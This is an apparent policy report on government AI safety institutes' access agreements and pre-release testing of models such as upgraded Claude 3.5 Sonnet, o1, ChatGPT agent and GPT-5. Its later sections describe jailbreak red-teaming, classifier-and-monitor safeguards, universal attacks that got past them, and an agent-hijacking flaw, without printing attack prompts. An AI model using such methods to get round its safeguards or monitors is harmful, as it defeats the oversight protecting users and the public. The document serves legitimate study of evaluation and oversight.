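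These are good reasons to protect models, test items and unrepaired flaws, but much weaker reasons to keep the rules secret. A competitor would gain little from knowing whether a company may edit the institute's report or how long the minimum testing window is. NIST could publish a standard agreement with the company names, dates and security arrangements removed, following the principle of partial release that FOIA applies to other records.

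Because the rules are secret, a company can truthfully announce that the government tested its model without customers knowing whether the institute had two days or two months, or whether the company could block an unfavourable conclusion. Rival developers also cannot check that they got equal terms. Protect Democracy has a similar concern about the 2026 framework, that companies' financial ties to the president's political interests could influence how the government treats them. It does not show that this has happened, but undisclosed terms make the suspicion hard to disprove.

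Some people close to the subject also reject the idea that openness would weaken the United States. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the Office of Senator Ted Budd, presents publication as a way to keep the country's competitive edge. According to El-Mallawany's summary of an August 2026 essay by Jake Taylor, the institute's first director under the name CAISI, Taylor argued that trusted and independent testing standards matter more than any claimed risk of disclosure. Both were writing mainly about findings and testing tools, but the argument is stronger for the terms of the agreements, which contain fewer secrets.

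### The agreements on the six points

The table separates what NIST or a company has stated about the US agreements from what follows indirectly and from what remains unknown.

| Point | Stated | Inferred | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives findings | Developers receive feedback. Experts from other agencies may take part in tests. The UK institute was to help with feedback. | Other agencies and the UK institute see at least some results. | How much detail each receives, and whether the developer must receive everything. |
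| Who may publish | Nothing. | The institute needs consent or other legal authority to publish a company's trade secrets. | Whether a developer can veto or edit the institute's own conclusions. |
| Testing window | Access begins before release and continues afterwards. | The parties may settle the length for each model. | Any minimum length, and any time set aside for a feedback round. |
| Version tested | Major new models, frequently with reduced or removed safeguards. | Some tests use a version that differs from the product. | Whether the institute must receive the release version or hear about later changes. |
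| Unseen items | Nothing about the developers' agreements. | The institute could use private items, such as those from its work with Scale, or classified ones. | Whether it has an agreed right to withhold them, and whether it uses them on the release version. |
| After a bad result | Product improvements are voluntary. | A bad result does not by itself delay a release. | Whether a developer has promised to respond, or to explain why it did not. |

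No general US law requires the institute to give a developer its test items or results, but a memorandum could contain such a promise, so it is unknown whether the institute may withhold findings from a developer. It can withhold findings from the public, and it usually has to withhold a company's trade secrets. The law does not require a final untouched test before release, and a developer could skip one without a penalty even if a memorandum calls for it.

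## The UK institute's voluntary access and its rules on secrecy

The terms of the US memoranda are secret, but the British government has published its memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The UK institute has also published a policy on test methods and results. These documents contain very little about access to models before release. That access goes back to promises made in 2023, which ministers described as firmer than the written record supports.

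### The promises at Bletchley Park

In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Engadget's *Google, OpenAI will share AI models with the UK government* reported that it was unclear what data the companies would share. The promise also leaves the timing open, since a company can give priority access to a model already on sale.

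Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, and on its second day the UK, as chair, issued a statement on testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the European Union and ten companies "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks. Elsewhere the UK government counts nine companies, probably because it treats Google and Google DeepMind, which the statement lists separately, as one.

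In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak called the outcome a "historic agreement" to test models before and after their release, and said companies should not be left to "mark their own homework". The participants' statement was weaker than this. It acknowledged that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment, and that governments have an increasing role in seeing that external evaluations take place. No company undertook to hand over a model by a certain date, or to delay a release if a test went badly.

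The governments' role also applied mainly to models developed in their own countries. Most of the companies on the list were American, so Britain's claim to test their models depended on goodwill and on a general provision for countries where the models would be deployed.

The governments planned to share test results with other countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". The statement does not commit them to giving the results to the developer or publishing them.

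### What the developers wanted to know

Three months later the Financial Times reported that companies were asking the UK institute to explain its tests. According to Gale's (2024) summary of the report, *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*, they wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. They also urged the institute to work faster. Another second-hand account, MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*, adds that the companies asked which tests the institute was running and how it would give feedback.

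The institute's chair and the government replied publicly to the complaints, which had come from unnamed sources. Ian Hogarth, the chair, wrote that companies had agreed to government testing before release and that the institute was "putting that into practice". A government spokesperson said testing was already under way and that the institute "will share findings with developers as appropriate". The spokesperson added that if testing found risks, the government "would expect" developers to take any relevant action before launch.

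The words "as appropriate" let the institute decide what a developer learns. The phrase "would expect" does not set a condition of release, and the newspaper's sources stressed that companies had no legal duty to change or delay a product. The two summaries differ on how much the companies had promised. MSPoweruser reports that they had agreed to adjust their models if the institute found flaws, while Gale writes only that they would "potentially" change things. The Bletchley statement does not fully support either version. It makes developers responsible for fixing vulnerabilities but does not tie this to the findings of a government test.

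The companies had good reason to ask about timing, because a developer cannot plan a launch around a test of unknown length. An institute can explain how it will report a flaw without revealing how it looks for one, but telling a developer exactly which tests the institute will run is riskier. The companies were still asking these questions in February 2024, which suggests that no standard agreement had yet settled how long testing would last or what form the feedback would take.

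According to MSPoweruser, the institute had nevertheless begun testing existing and unreleased models, including Google's Gemini Ultra. The tests focused on misuse and were run with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Google DeepMind confirmed that it was working with the institute, but OpenAI and Meta declined to comment.

By November 2024 the institute had tested 16 models in a year, according to Hersey (2024) in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. Officials said that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic came forward because the institute was "world leading", and that the legislation the government had promised would make it easier to work with more companies. The total is a poor measure of how well companies kept the Bletchley promises, because it does not separate unreleased models from those already on the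 market. The institute had tested some publicly available models and published headline results from those tests in May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*.

### The policy on test methods

On 9 February 2024, within days of the Financial Times report, the AI Safety Institute (2024) published its approach to evaluations. It described itself as an independent evaluator and said that details of its methodology are "kept confidential to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". This is the closest Britain has to a written policy of withholding information from developers.

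The sentence does not specify whom the institute keeps the details from. Developers are the obvious candidates, because they are best placed to manipulate a result by tuning a model, and they were asking about the institute's tests when it published the policy. But it could also mean the public, because test questions that appear on a website can end up in a model's training data even if nobody intends it. In that case, the institute could show its questions to a developer in confidence and still follow its policy.

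The policy covers methods, and the institute treats results differently. It gives developers feedback, but "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy", and it is "ultimately not responsible for release decisions". It sets no limit on how much of a result it may report, and does not promise to report everything. A developer might therefore have to decide whether to postpone a launch because of a worrying result without being able to check how the institute reached that result. This is the best argument for telling developers more. Keeping a reserve of unreported items would address much of this argument, but the policy does not mention one.

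The institute published the types of test it might use. It might put set questions to a model automatically, or ask experts to probe the model and try to break its safeguards, which is known as red-teaming. In human uplift studies, it would compare how well people carry out a harmful task with a model's help and with existing tools such as internet search. It would also test agents on longer tasks that require planning and the use of tools.

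Secrecy matters most for fixed sets of questions, because developers could train their models on them. Developers can prepare much less for requests that experts invent during a session, and they would find it hard to tune a model to the results of a study with human volunteers. In one early project, the institute's researchers gave 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models released between 2021 and 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. With so few questions, the later figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. If developers had trained on the questions, the rise might have shown only that the newer models had memorized the answers.

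Developers are also not parties to the policy, which is the institute's own statement. A company could refuse access to its next model unless it sees the questions, and the institute would then have to break its policy or give up the test.

### What the institute publishes

The institute aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, "with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive, or national security-related information". It therefore chooses what to publish, but the restriction on proprietary information may give developers some say. A company could argue, for example, that describing how a safeguard failed would reveal how it works. The policy does not specify who would settle such a dispute.

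The same document contains an example of selective publication. The institute worked with Faculty AI, a British company, to try to get past the safeguards of language models. Basic prompting sometimes worked immediately, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. The institute did not name the models or print the prompts that worked. Readers learned that some models had weak safeguards, but a business choosing between two products could not tell whether either was one of them.

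The UK institute was more open about a study of bias, where publication carried less risk. It asked a model to give career advice to teenagers from different backgrounds. For a teenager interested in French and history, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% of the time if they were less affluent. The institute also published an image prompt from a related experiment, but again did not name the models. Withholding a working attack helps prevent misuse, but it is less clear how withholding the name of a model that gives biased career advice would do so.

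The absence of a report on a model is not evidence that the model did well, because outsiders cannot tell whether the institute tested it at all. In early 2024 the institute had about two dozen researchers and could not test every released model. It chose models by their estimated risk, based on the computing power used to train them and how widely available they would be.

In its 2024 approach, the institute also described itself as a "secondary check" and said its goal was not to designate any system as "safe". Later, as the AI Security Institute, it wrote that the science was too new for independent evaluations to serve as certification, though they could verify companies' claims and encourage them to make their models safer. This caution is justified, but a final test could still be used, without certifying a model as safe, to establish that the release version still gives dangerous help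 more often than the developer and the institute had agreed to accept. The institute's published approach sets no such threshold.

### Sharing results with the US institute

In April 2024 the UK and the United States signed an agreement to work together on testing advanced AI, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*. The institutes intended to make their work interoperable, so that each could use the other's methods and findings.

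The UK institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and passed the results to the US institute under this agreement. The model came out in June 2024, about two months before NIST announced its own memorandum with Anthropic. The US institute therefore received a foreign government's findings on an unreleased American model before it had a formal agreement with the developer.

A developer that gives one institute access therefore has to allow for the other seeing at least some of the results. It is unclear how much detail the UK institute passed on, or whether it needed Anthropic's consent. The test's length and findings do not appear to be public, nor does any record of whether Anthropic changed the model afterwards. The case is good evidence that the two institutes could share results, but almost no evidence of the test's quality. The institutes went further in late 2024, when they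 tested models jointly.

Two institutes that pool their secret test questions have a larger reserve than either would have alone, which makes it easier to bring new questions to a final test. But if one institute shows a question to a developer, the other can no longer use it as an unseen question with that developer. The institutes would need a common rule on what each may disclose.

A later memorandum between the two governments, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, commits the institutes to work towards best practices in measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff. Its passage on the institutes does not mention test results, although staff who move between them will take some knowledge of the tests with them.

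### The memoranda with developers

The UK government's three memoranda with developers are mostly about economic growth and public services, and each contains only a short passage on the institute. The British party to all three is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the institute is part of. Microsoft and the institute announced a partnership in May 2026, but its text does not appear to be public.

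| Clause | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Microsoft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary and not legally binding | Voluntary and not legally binding | Voluntary and not legally binding; lasts 36 months | Apparently unpublished |
| Access to models | No clause | No clause | "Priority technical access" to frontier models | Apparently unpublished |
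| Information sharing | Continued joint research on capabilities and security risks | May include a new "technical information sharing programme" | "Enhanced technical information exchange" on capabilities, their effects and emerging risks | Joint research on evaluation methods and safeguards, according to the announcements |
| Confidentiality | No clause | No clause | Rules for personal data only | Apparently unpublished |
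| Publication of test results | No clause | No clause | No clause | Apparently unpublished |

The wording on information sharing became more ambitious during 2025. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the parties continue their existing research. Five months later, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) raised the possibility of a new programme for sharing technical information, but it uses the word "may" and does not commit either side to setting one up.

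Only the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) mentions access to models. It lists the kinds of information the company will exchange with the institute, including signs that AI progress is accelerating. But its provision for "priority technical access", in a sentence about joint research, is hardly more precise than the phrase Sunak used in June 2023. It does not specify whether access comes before release or includes versions without safeguards.

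Google DeepMind signed a separate research memorandum with the institute. According to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), it provides for access to the company's proprietary models, data and ideas, and for joint reports. The first research topics include how to monitor a model's written reasoning and how AI affects the economy. The commitment to publish applies to this joint research, so it does not give the institute a right to publish unfavourable results from pre-deployment tests.

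Isaac and Larter add that the company is working with the institute to build more robust evaluations. The AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* and Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describe similar work on methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and safeguards. A company that helps to design an evaluation also learns how it works, which is in tension with the institute's policy of keeping its methods confidential. Collaboration and confidentiality are compatible if the institute alone writes the final test items.

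The wider partnerships raise a further doubt about independence, because the department that oversees the institute also wants the companies to invest in Britain and supply the government with AI. In its memorandum with the government, Google DeepMind agrees to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer, and both sides declare that taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it competes for contracts. Kahn (2025), in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government focused on science*, asked whether the deal could affect the institute's objectivity, and the company replied that this was "a separate kind of relationship". There is no evidence that the institute has softened a finding to protect a commercial deal, but it publishes only some of its results, so outsiders would struggle to detect it if it had.

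### Are there separate access agreements?

The testing began before the memoranda were signed, so they cannot be its original basis. Google DeepMind dates its work with the UK institute to November 2023, two years before its memorandum. The institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight months before Anthropic signed its memorandum, and the memorandum with OpenAI refers to an "existing partnership".

Some other understanding must therefore have governed access, and it may have been a written contract. All three memoranda are "without prejudice" to binding agreements, meaning they leave any such agreements unaffected, and the Google DeepMind one refers to "existing or future" agreements. This is weak evidence of a contract, because lawyers often include such wording as a precaution. The material that companies have shared is stronger evidence. According to the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and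 OpenAI provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards for safeguard testing in 2025. A company would be unlikely to do that without a confidentiality agreement.

The UK institute probably has unpublished agreements of this kind with at least some developers. They could set the most important terms, such as whether a company can review a report before publication or ask to see the test items. They could also leave both to be negotiated for each model.

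### The UK arrangements on the six points

The UK institute gives developers feedback on its findings "as appropriate", and has shared results with the US institute at least once. Its 2024 approach also mentions channels for sharing information with policymakers, researchers and the public, but does not specify how much detail each group should get.

The institute says it decides what to publish, subject to its restrictions on proprietary and sensitive information. Whether a developer can block or edit a report is unknown.

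No published document sets a minimum number of days for testing or reserves time for a feedback round. The 36-month term in the memorandum with Google DeepMind covers the partnership, not any test.

None of the three memoranda requires a developer to give the institute the release version for testing, or to tell it about changes made after a test.

The UK institute's policy allows it to withhold test items from developers. NIST has not publicly said the same of the US institute. However, neither the UK policy nor the memoranda commit the UK institute to testing the finished model on items the developer has not seen.

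In 2024 the government expected developers to act, before launch, on any risks found in testing. The later memoranda mention joint work to reduce risks or remedy threats, but none makes a release depend on it.

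## The first joint tests and the length of testing windows

The published agreements do not specify how long testing lasts, so the best evidence of how much time testers get is in the test reports. In late 2024 the US and UK institutes jointly tested two models before release and published a detailed technical report on each. Neither report gives the number of days the testers had.

### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

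Before Anthropic released an upgraded version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model on 22 October 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) tested its abilities in biology, cyber-attacks, and software and AI development, and tried to get past its safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the model with its predecessor and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and for some tests with OpenAI's o1-preview. They warned that the comparison was not a fair ranking, partly because they had tuned their software for the two Anthropic models.

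In most of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software, called scaffolding, sent the model a task and a list of tools, then ran each command it proposed and returned the result until the model finished or ran out of steps. The scores therefore depend on the scaffolding as well as the model.

The US institute tested cyber-attack skills with Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. To solve a challenge, the agent must find a piece of text hidden in a vulnerable computer system. It had ten attempts at each challenge and up to 100 messages per attempt. The model solved 26.5% of challenges on an average attempt, with a standard error of 6.6 percentage points. Any gap between the model and the best comparison model was smaller than the measurement error.

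The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and graded them by the skill they require. The upgraded Sonnet solved five (36%) of the 14 "apprentice" tasks, which call for one to three years of professional experience, and its predecessor solved four (29%).

In biology, the US institute used multiple-choice questions about laboratory research from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark with scores from human experts. The model was clearly weaker than the experts at planning molecular cloning, understanding laboratory protocols and reading figures. It matched them at reading tables and, with programming tools, slightly outperformed them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute wrote that it was not publishing its biology findings "at this time".

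The safeguard results were the most worrying. The US institute tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and variants of them led the model to comply with most harmful requests in every category tested. The UK institute reused an attack it had tuned against the previous Sonnet, without changing it. On harmful requests from HarmBench, a public set, the upgraded model complied 77.8% of the time on a single attempt, and at least once in five attempts for 97.8% of the requests. A simple template for attacking agents raised compliance on another set from 12.9% to 84.4%. The institutes noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other AI systems.

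The UK institute published these rates but did not disclose the method behind its main attack, which it called only "Known Attack #1".

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 5 December 2024. In their second joint report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested o1 in the same three areas of capability but did not test its safeguards, and they did not explain why. The version they tested lacked some of the mitigations planned for the public release, so attacks on it would have revealed little about the released model's safeguards.

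That version also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, then ran all the tests. Some problems remained, so they revised the scaffolding again and reran all the tests. They cautioned that a version of o1 better optimised for tools might score higher.

The clearest advance was on Cybench, where o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had. It solved four more of the 40 challenges than the best comparison model. The standard errors in the table below mainly reflect which challenges were in the set, and every model faced the same ones, so the errors make this lead look less meaningful than it is. Staff from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also reviewed records of the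 attempts.

Elsewhere, o1 mostly matched or trailed the comparison models. One passage in the report gives o1's score on the UK institute's apprentice-level tasks as 46%, but the detailed results and the US and UK institutes' public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, both give 36%. The UK institute again published nothing on biology.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
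|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (US), solved within ten attempts | 32.5% | 35% | 45.0% ± 8.0 | 35.0% ± 7.6 |
| UK cyber tasks for technical non-experts, within ten attempts | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK cyber tasks at apprentice level, within ten attempts | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US), average score | 57.3% ± 7.3 | 46.2% ± 5.3 | 47.7% ± 4.0 | 48.7% ± 6.9 |
| UK software engineering tasks, single attempt | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
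| UK general reasoning tasks, single attempt | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The figures after the ± signs are one standard error, in percentage points. On the machine-learning tasks, 0% is the performance of a simple starting solution and 100% is generally the best human result.

The institutes called both sets of findings preliminary and said nobody should take them as a sign that either model was safe or appropriate to release.

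### How long the testers had, and who learned the results when

Both reports describe the testing window only as "a limited period" of access. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, which accompanied the upgraded Sonnet, mentions the joint test without giving dates. OpenAI (2024) states in its o1 system card that outside red-teamers had access to successive snapshots of the model from October to early December, roughly two months, but does not give the dates of the institutes' access.

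The joint report gives Sonnet's release date as 22 October in one place and 10 October in another. The earlier date may be when the institutes received the model, which would have given them at most 12 days to test it before its release, but it could also be a mistake.

Each developer received the initial findings before it released its model, but the date is again unstated, so it is impossible to tell whether Anthropic had weeks or hours to respond to the safeguard results. US AISI and UK AISI published their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* on 19 November, 28 days after the model's release. The o1 results became public on 18 December, 13 days after that model's release.

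On release day, customers could read that two governments had tested the model but not what they had found. Anthropic's addendum contains none of the institutes' results, and OpenAI stated that its system card did not include them. For four weeks, Anthropic and the institutes knew that an attack developed for the old Sonnet still worked on the new one, but businesses adopting the new model did not. The institutes may have needed the time to write up their work. Keeping the attack secret would not have required the delay, since the report they eventually published did not describe it.

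The table lists what the institutes and developers disclosed about each evaluator's window and the version it tested.

| Model | Evaluator | Window before release | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US and UK institutes | "Limited period"; number of days not given | "Pre-deployment version", listed under the released version's name |
| o1 | US and UK institutes | "Limited period"; number of days not given | Early version without the full mitigations |
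| o1 | OpenAI's outside red-teamers | October to early December 2024 | Several snapshots at different stages |
| o1 | METR, a research non-profit | Not given in OpenAI's system card | An earlier checkpoint |
| o1 | OpenAI | Throughout development, with a final round before launch | Near-final version with mitigations |

### How close the tested version was to the product

The institutes warned that an updated version of Sonnet might produce different results, but they referred to the model they tested by Anthropic's product name for it. They may have tested the final model, or they may have used that name for a slightly earlier checkpoint.

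The o1 report allows a partial comparison between the tested and released versions of Sonnet, because US AISI and UK AISI used the released version as one of their comparison models. The released version solved 14 Cybench challenges within ten attempts, compared with 13 in the earlier test. Its score on the UK's apprentice-level tasks rose from 36% to 46%, and its score for improving machine-learning models fell from 57.3% to 48.6%. These changes are small for tests with so few tasks, and the testers had also altered some tasks and limits in the meantime. The results therefore show no sign of a large difference in capability between the two versions. The report did not cover Sonnet's safeguards.

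The gap was larger with o1, and the institutes acknowledged it. It could have distorted the results in either direction. A model without its full mitigations may be more willing to help with a dangerous task than the one customers receive, which would make the product look more dangerous than it is. Faulty tool use would make the product look less capable than it is. The institutes made no claim about other versions of o1.

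OpenAI's published results do not remove the uncertainty, because OpenAI ran its main risk tests on a "near-final" model and warned that the production model's scores could differ, depending on its final parameters and the standing instructions it received. In June 2024, the UK institute had also tested a version of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic called near-final.

### What a short window does to a score

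With less time, testers can make fewer attempts at each task. If a model succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that succeeds at a task in 1% of attempts has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 95% chance in 300. An attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked, as a hacker often can, needs only one success. In the o1 test, the model solved one of the three new cryptography challenges in one of its ten attempts. If the testers had made only three of those attempts, chosen at random, they would have had a 70% chance of missing that success.

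The same effect appeared across whole groups of tasks. On the UK institute's shorter software and reasoning tasks, o1's average success rate rose from 55% on a single attempt to 84% when it needed only one success in up to ten attempts. On three groups of longer tasks it rose from 12% to 50%, though with a standard error of 24 points. In biology, the US institute asked o1 each of 33 questions about molecular cloning 20 times and took its most frequent answer. Scored this way, o1 matched the human experts, which it had not done with single answers.

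Cost also limits the number of attempts. Because of the cost, the US institute did not repeat the 20-answer method on 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences. Computers can run many attempts at once. An attempt at one of the machine-learning tasks in the Sonnet test could take ten hours, but most finished within four.

A short window probably does more harm by limiting the work people must do between runs. Testers have to read the records of failed attempts, work out whether the model or the scaffolding was at fault, make fixes and start again. This work made a large difference in METR's test of an earlier o1 checkpoint, which OpenAI describes in its system card. With simple scaffolding, the checkpoint appeared to do worse than a public model. After METR adapted the scaffolding, partly by having the agent choose among six options at each step, the checkpoint did better than the best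 public model had done with simple scaffolding. It performed about as well as people who had two hours for each attempt.

Even then, METR estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for instance because the model used its tools incorrectly. METR did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. Sharing such details can save an evaluator days of trial and error, so the usefulness of a testing window depends on how much technical information the developer provides.

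Anthropic found a similar effect when it tested the upgraded Sonnet on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. The model's success rate rose from 14.9% to 22% when Anthropic improved the prompt and allowed 50 steps instead of 15. On Cybench, however, cutting the limit from 100 messages to 50 lowered the model's score by less than one percentage point, which suggests that raising it above 100 would have added little. o1 kept finding new solutions with more messages after the other models had levelled off, so an evaluator cannot be sure in advance whether a higher limit will help a given model.

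Testers can also investigate a failure by giving the model hints. In the Sonnet test, the UK institute returned to some cyber tasks the model had failed. In one, the model formed a correct plan for redirecting victims to a false address but could not carry it out even with an operator's help. That failure is better evidence of a real limit than ten failed automatic attempts. For o1, the UK institute wrote that time constraints and other limitations prevented it from assessing the upper limit of the model's capabilities, and that more manual probing would have helped.

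A short window may also leave no time to test again after a developer fixes something. Neither joint report describes a retest after a change by the developer. The testers did a second full run on o1, but this was after they repaired their own scaffolding. If Anthropic had strengthened Sonnet's safeguards in response to the findings, the testers would have needed time to adapt their attacks to the new defences, because repeating the old attacks would not have been enough to check the fix.

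The UK institute's main attack achieved 98.7% compliance on HarmBench with the old Sonnet, for which the institute had designed it, and 77.8% with the new one. US AISI and UK AISI pointed out that such a drop may mean only that the attack transferred imperfectly. Two other public attacks gave conflicting results. Compliance on a single attempt with one of them rose from 25% for the old model to 35.7% for the new, while compliance over 20 attempts with the other fell from 53% to 19%.

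For these reasons, a measured capability is better read as a lower bound, because it shows only what the model did with the scaffolding and effort the testers had available. OpenAI describes its own evaluations the same way, since better prompts, further training or longer attempts might reveal more. Testing can therefore show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one. In safeguard tests, the rate at which the model complies with harmful requests is likewise a lower bound on its vulnerability.

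Some errors, however, push capability scores up. The model scored slightly lower on the UK institute's private cyber tasks than on its public ones, possibly because it had seen some of the public tasks in training, but there were too few tasks to be sure. The US institute acknowledged that its best-of-several results for machine learning were biased slightly upward because it used the same data to choose the best attempt and to score it. A score described as a lower bound also still has an ordinary margin of error, which was about eight points for o1 on Cybench.

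No testing window before release can match the months users will spend with a model afterwards. The institutes' agreements with developers also allowed testing after release, and the institutes planned longer tests of Sonnet for that period. OpenAI similarly argues that releasing models in stages and watching how people use them is an important supplement to its tests. This is a reasonable case for accepting some limits on testing before launch, but it is much weaker for open-weight models.

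### Could either test count as a final untouched test?

The o1 test could not cover the final version of the model, because OpenAI still had mitigations to add. The Sonnet test came closer to meeting the requirements. It covered the final version if the institutes had the final weights, and some of their test items were probably new to Anthropic. The UK institute had 32 private cyber tasks and used part of a private set of 115 requests for help with crime. It had not tuned any of its attacks on the upgraded model.

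But Anthropic received the findings before release and could still have changed the model or its filters. The institutes reported no pass mark and expressly declined to judge whether the model was fit for release. Most of the US institute's tests also came from public benchmarks, which cannot count as unseen.

OpenAI's servers had probably received the UK institute's private cyber tasks before the o1 test, because the institute had already run them on GPT-4o as a comparison for Sonnet. There is no evidence that OpenAI kept or used them. Still, an institute that wants to reserve tasks for a final test should avoid running them first on the same company's public models.

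The repeated runs on o1 are a smaller problem than they might seem, because the testers, not the developer, made adjustments between runs, improving their own scaffolding to help the model succeed at potentially dangerous tasks. A higher score counted against the model, so these changes made the test stricter.

A final test can take less time than the preparation for it. If an institute had already developed its scaffolding on an earlier checkpoint, and the scaffolding still worked, it might be able to run a reserve of private test items on the finished model in a few days, judging by how quickly most of the machine-learning attempts finished. The developer would have to set aside those days before launch.

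## Repeated safeguard testing with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

In 2025 the institutes went beyond single tests like those of 2024 and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic for months, testing, reporting and testing again. Both companies described this work on the same day in September, OpenAI in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) and Anthropic in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

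The testers mostly looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. A universal jailbreak is more dangerous than a single failure to refuse because someone trying to make a weapon would need many answers.

### What the testers could see

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025, browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but took precautions as if it could. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes several layers of protection. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast model, called a classifier, flags material about biology and passes it to a slower model, called the monitor, which determines whether the user may see the answer. Automated systems and human reviewers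 also look for accounts to ban.

The UK institute began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, the internal policy on biological misuse, and the monitor's written reasoning. OpenAI also switched off individual safeguards so the testers could examine the others separately, and it suspended account bans.

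Anthropic gave similar access to its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. Both institutes tested several versions of them before release, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic supplied models with every level of protection from none to full, documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, and its detailed rules on prohibited requests. The testers could also see the classifiers' scores for each attempt.

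Real attackers don't have this access. A tester who sees the score can tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt, and so finds flaws sooner. OpenAI says some of the failures would have been much harder for malicious users to discover. A successful attack by the institute therefore overstates how easily an outsider could do the same. But a long search by well-informed testers that found nothing would have been better evidence of safety than the same result from outsiders.

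### How the rounds ran

The UK institute and OpenAI went through four rounds of feedback on prototypes before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, and the two teams met about once a week. If the rounds started in May and ran back to back, each took 12 to 19 days on average.

The institute had this much time because it began testing before the product was finished. It started with o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and an earlier version of the safeguards. The testers found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all seven.

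Work continued until the release of GPT-5 on 7 August. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the institute found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's own refusals but not the monitor, and one that got past every layer. OpenAI was still patching that one when it published the card on release day. It argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account. It had some evidence for this from a two-day trial of the enforcement process for ChatGPT agent, in which its reviewers banned every active tester. The trial was short, however, and OpenAI does not say whether the testers were trying to avoid a ban.

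The UK institute filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports between May and August. Some led OpenAI to change the product or how it enforced its policies, and others led it to retrain parts of its classifiers.

The US institute, CAISI, instead tested whether an attacker could turn ChatGPT agent against its own user. It had early access and later tested the released product, where it found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. In certain circumstances, these could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but after further analysis it developed a demonstration attack that worked about half the time. A shorter test might well have ended with the first conclusion. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business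 day, the only repair time either company gives.

For GPT-5, CAISI worked under what OpenAI calls a "newly signed, updated agreement". OpenAI had therefore renegotiated its 2024 memorandum by early August 2025, almost nine months before NIST announced the renegotiated partnerships.

Anthropic gives far fewer numbers and dates than OpenAI. It was in daily contact with the testers during critical phases, and they found weaknesses before and after release. These included hidden instructions that misled the classifiers, several ways of disguising harmful content, and attacks that an automated system had refined. In one case Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to address a whole class of attack instead of patching one example, which is more likely to protect against attacks that nobody has reported yet.

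| System | Tester | Period | Findings | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, biological safeguards | UK institute, with early access for the US institute too | Four rounds, May to mid-July 2025 | Seven universal attacks | All patched by release |
| ChatGPT agent, product security | US institute | July 2025 | Two vulnerabilities | Both fixed within one business day |
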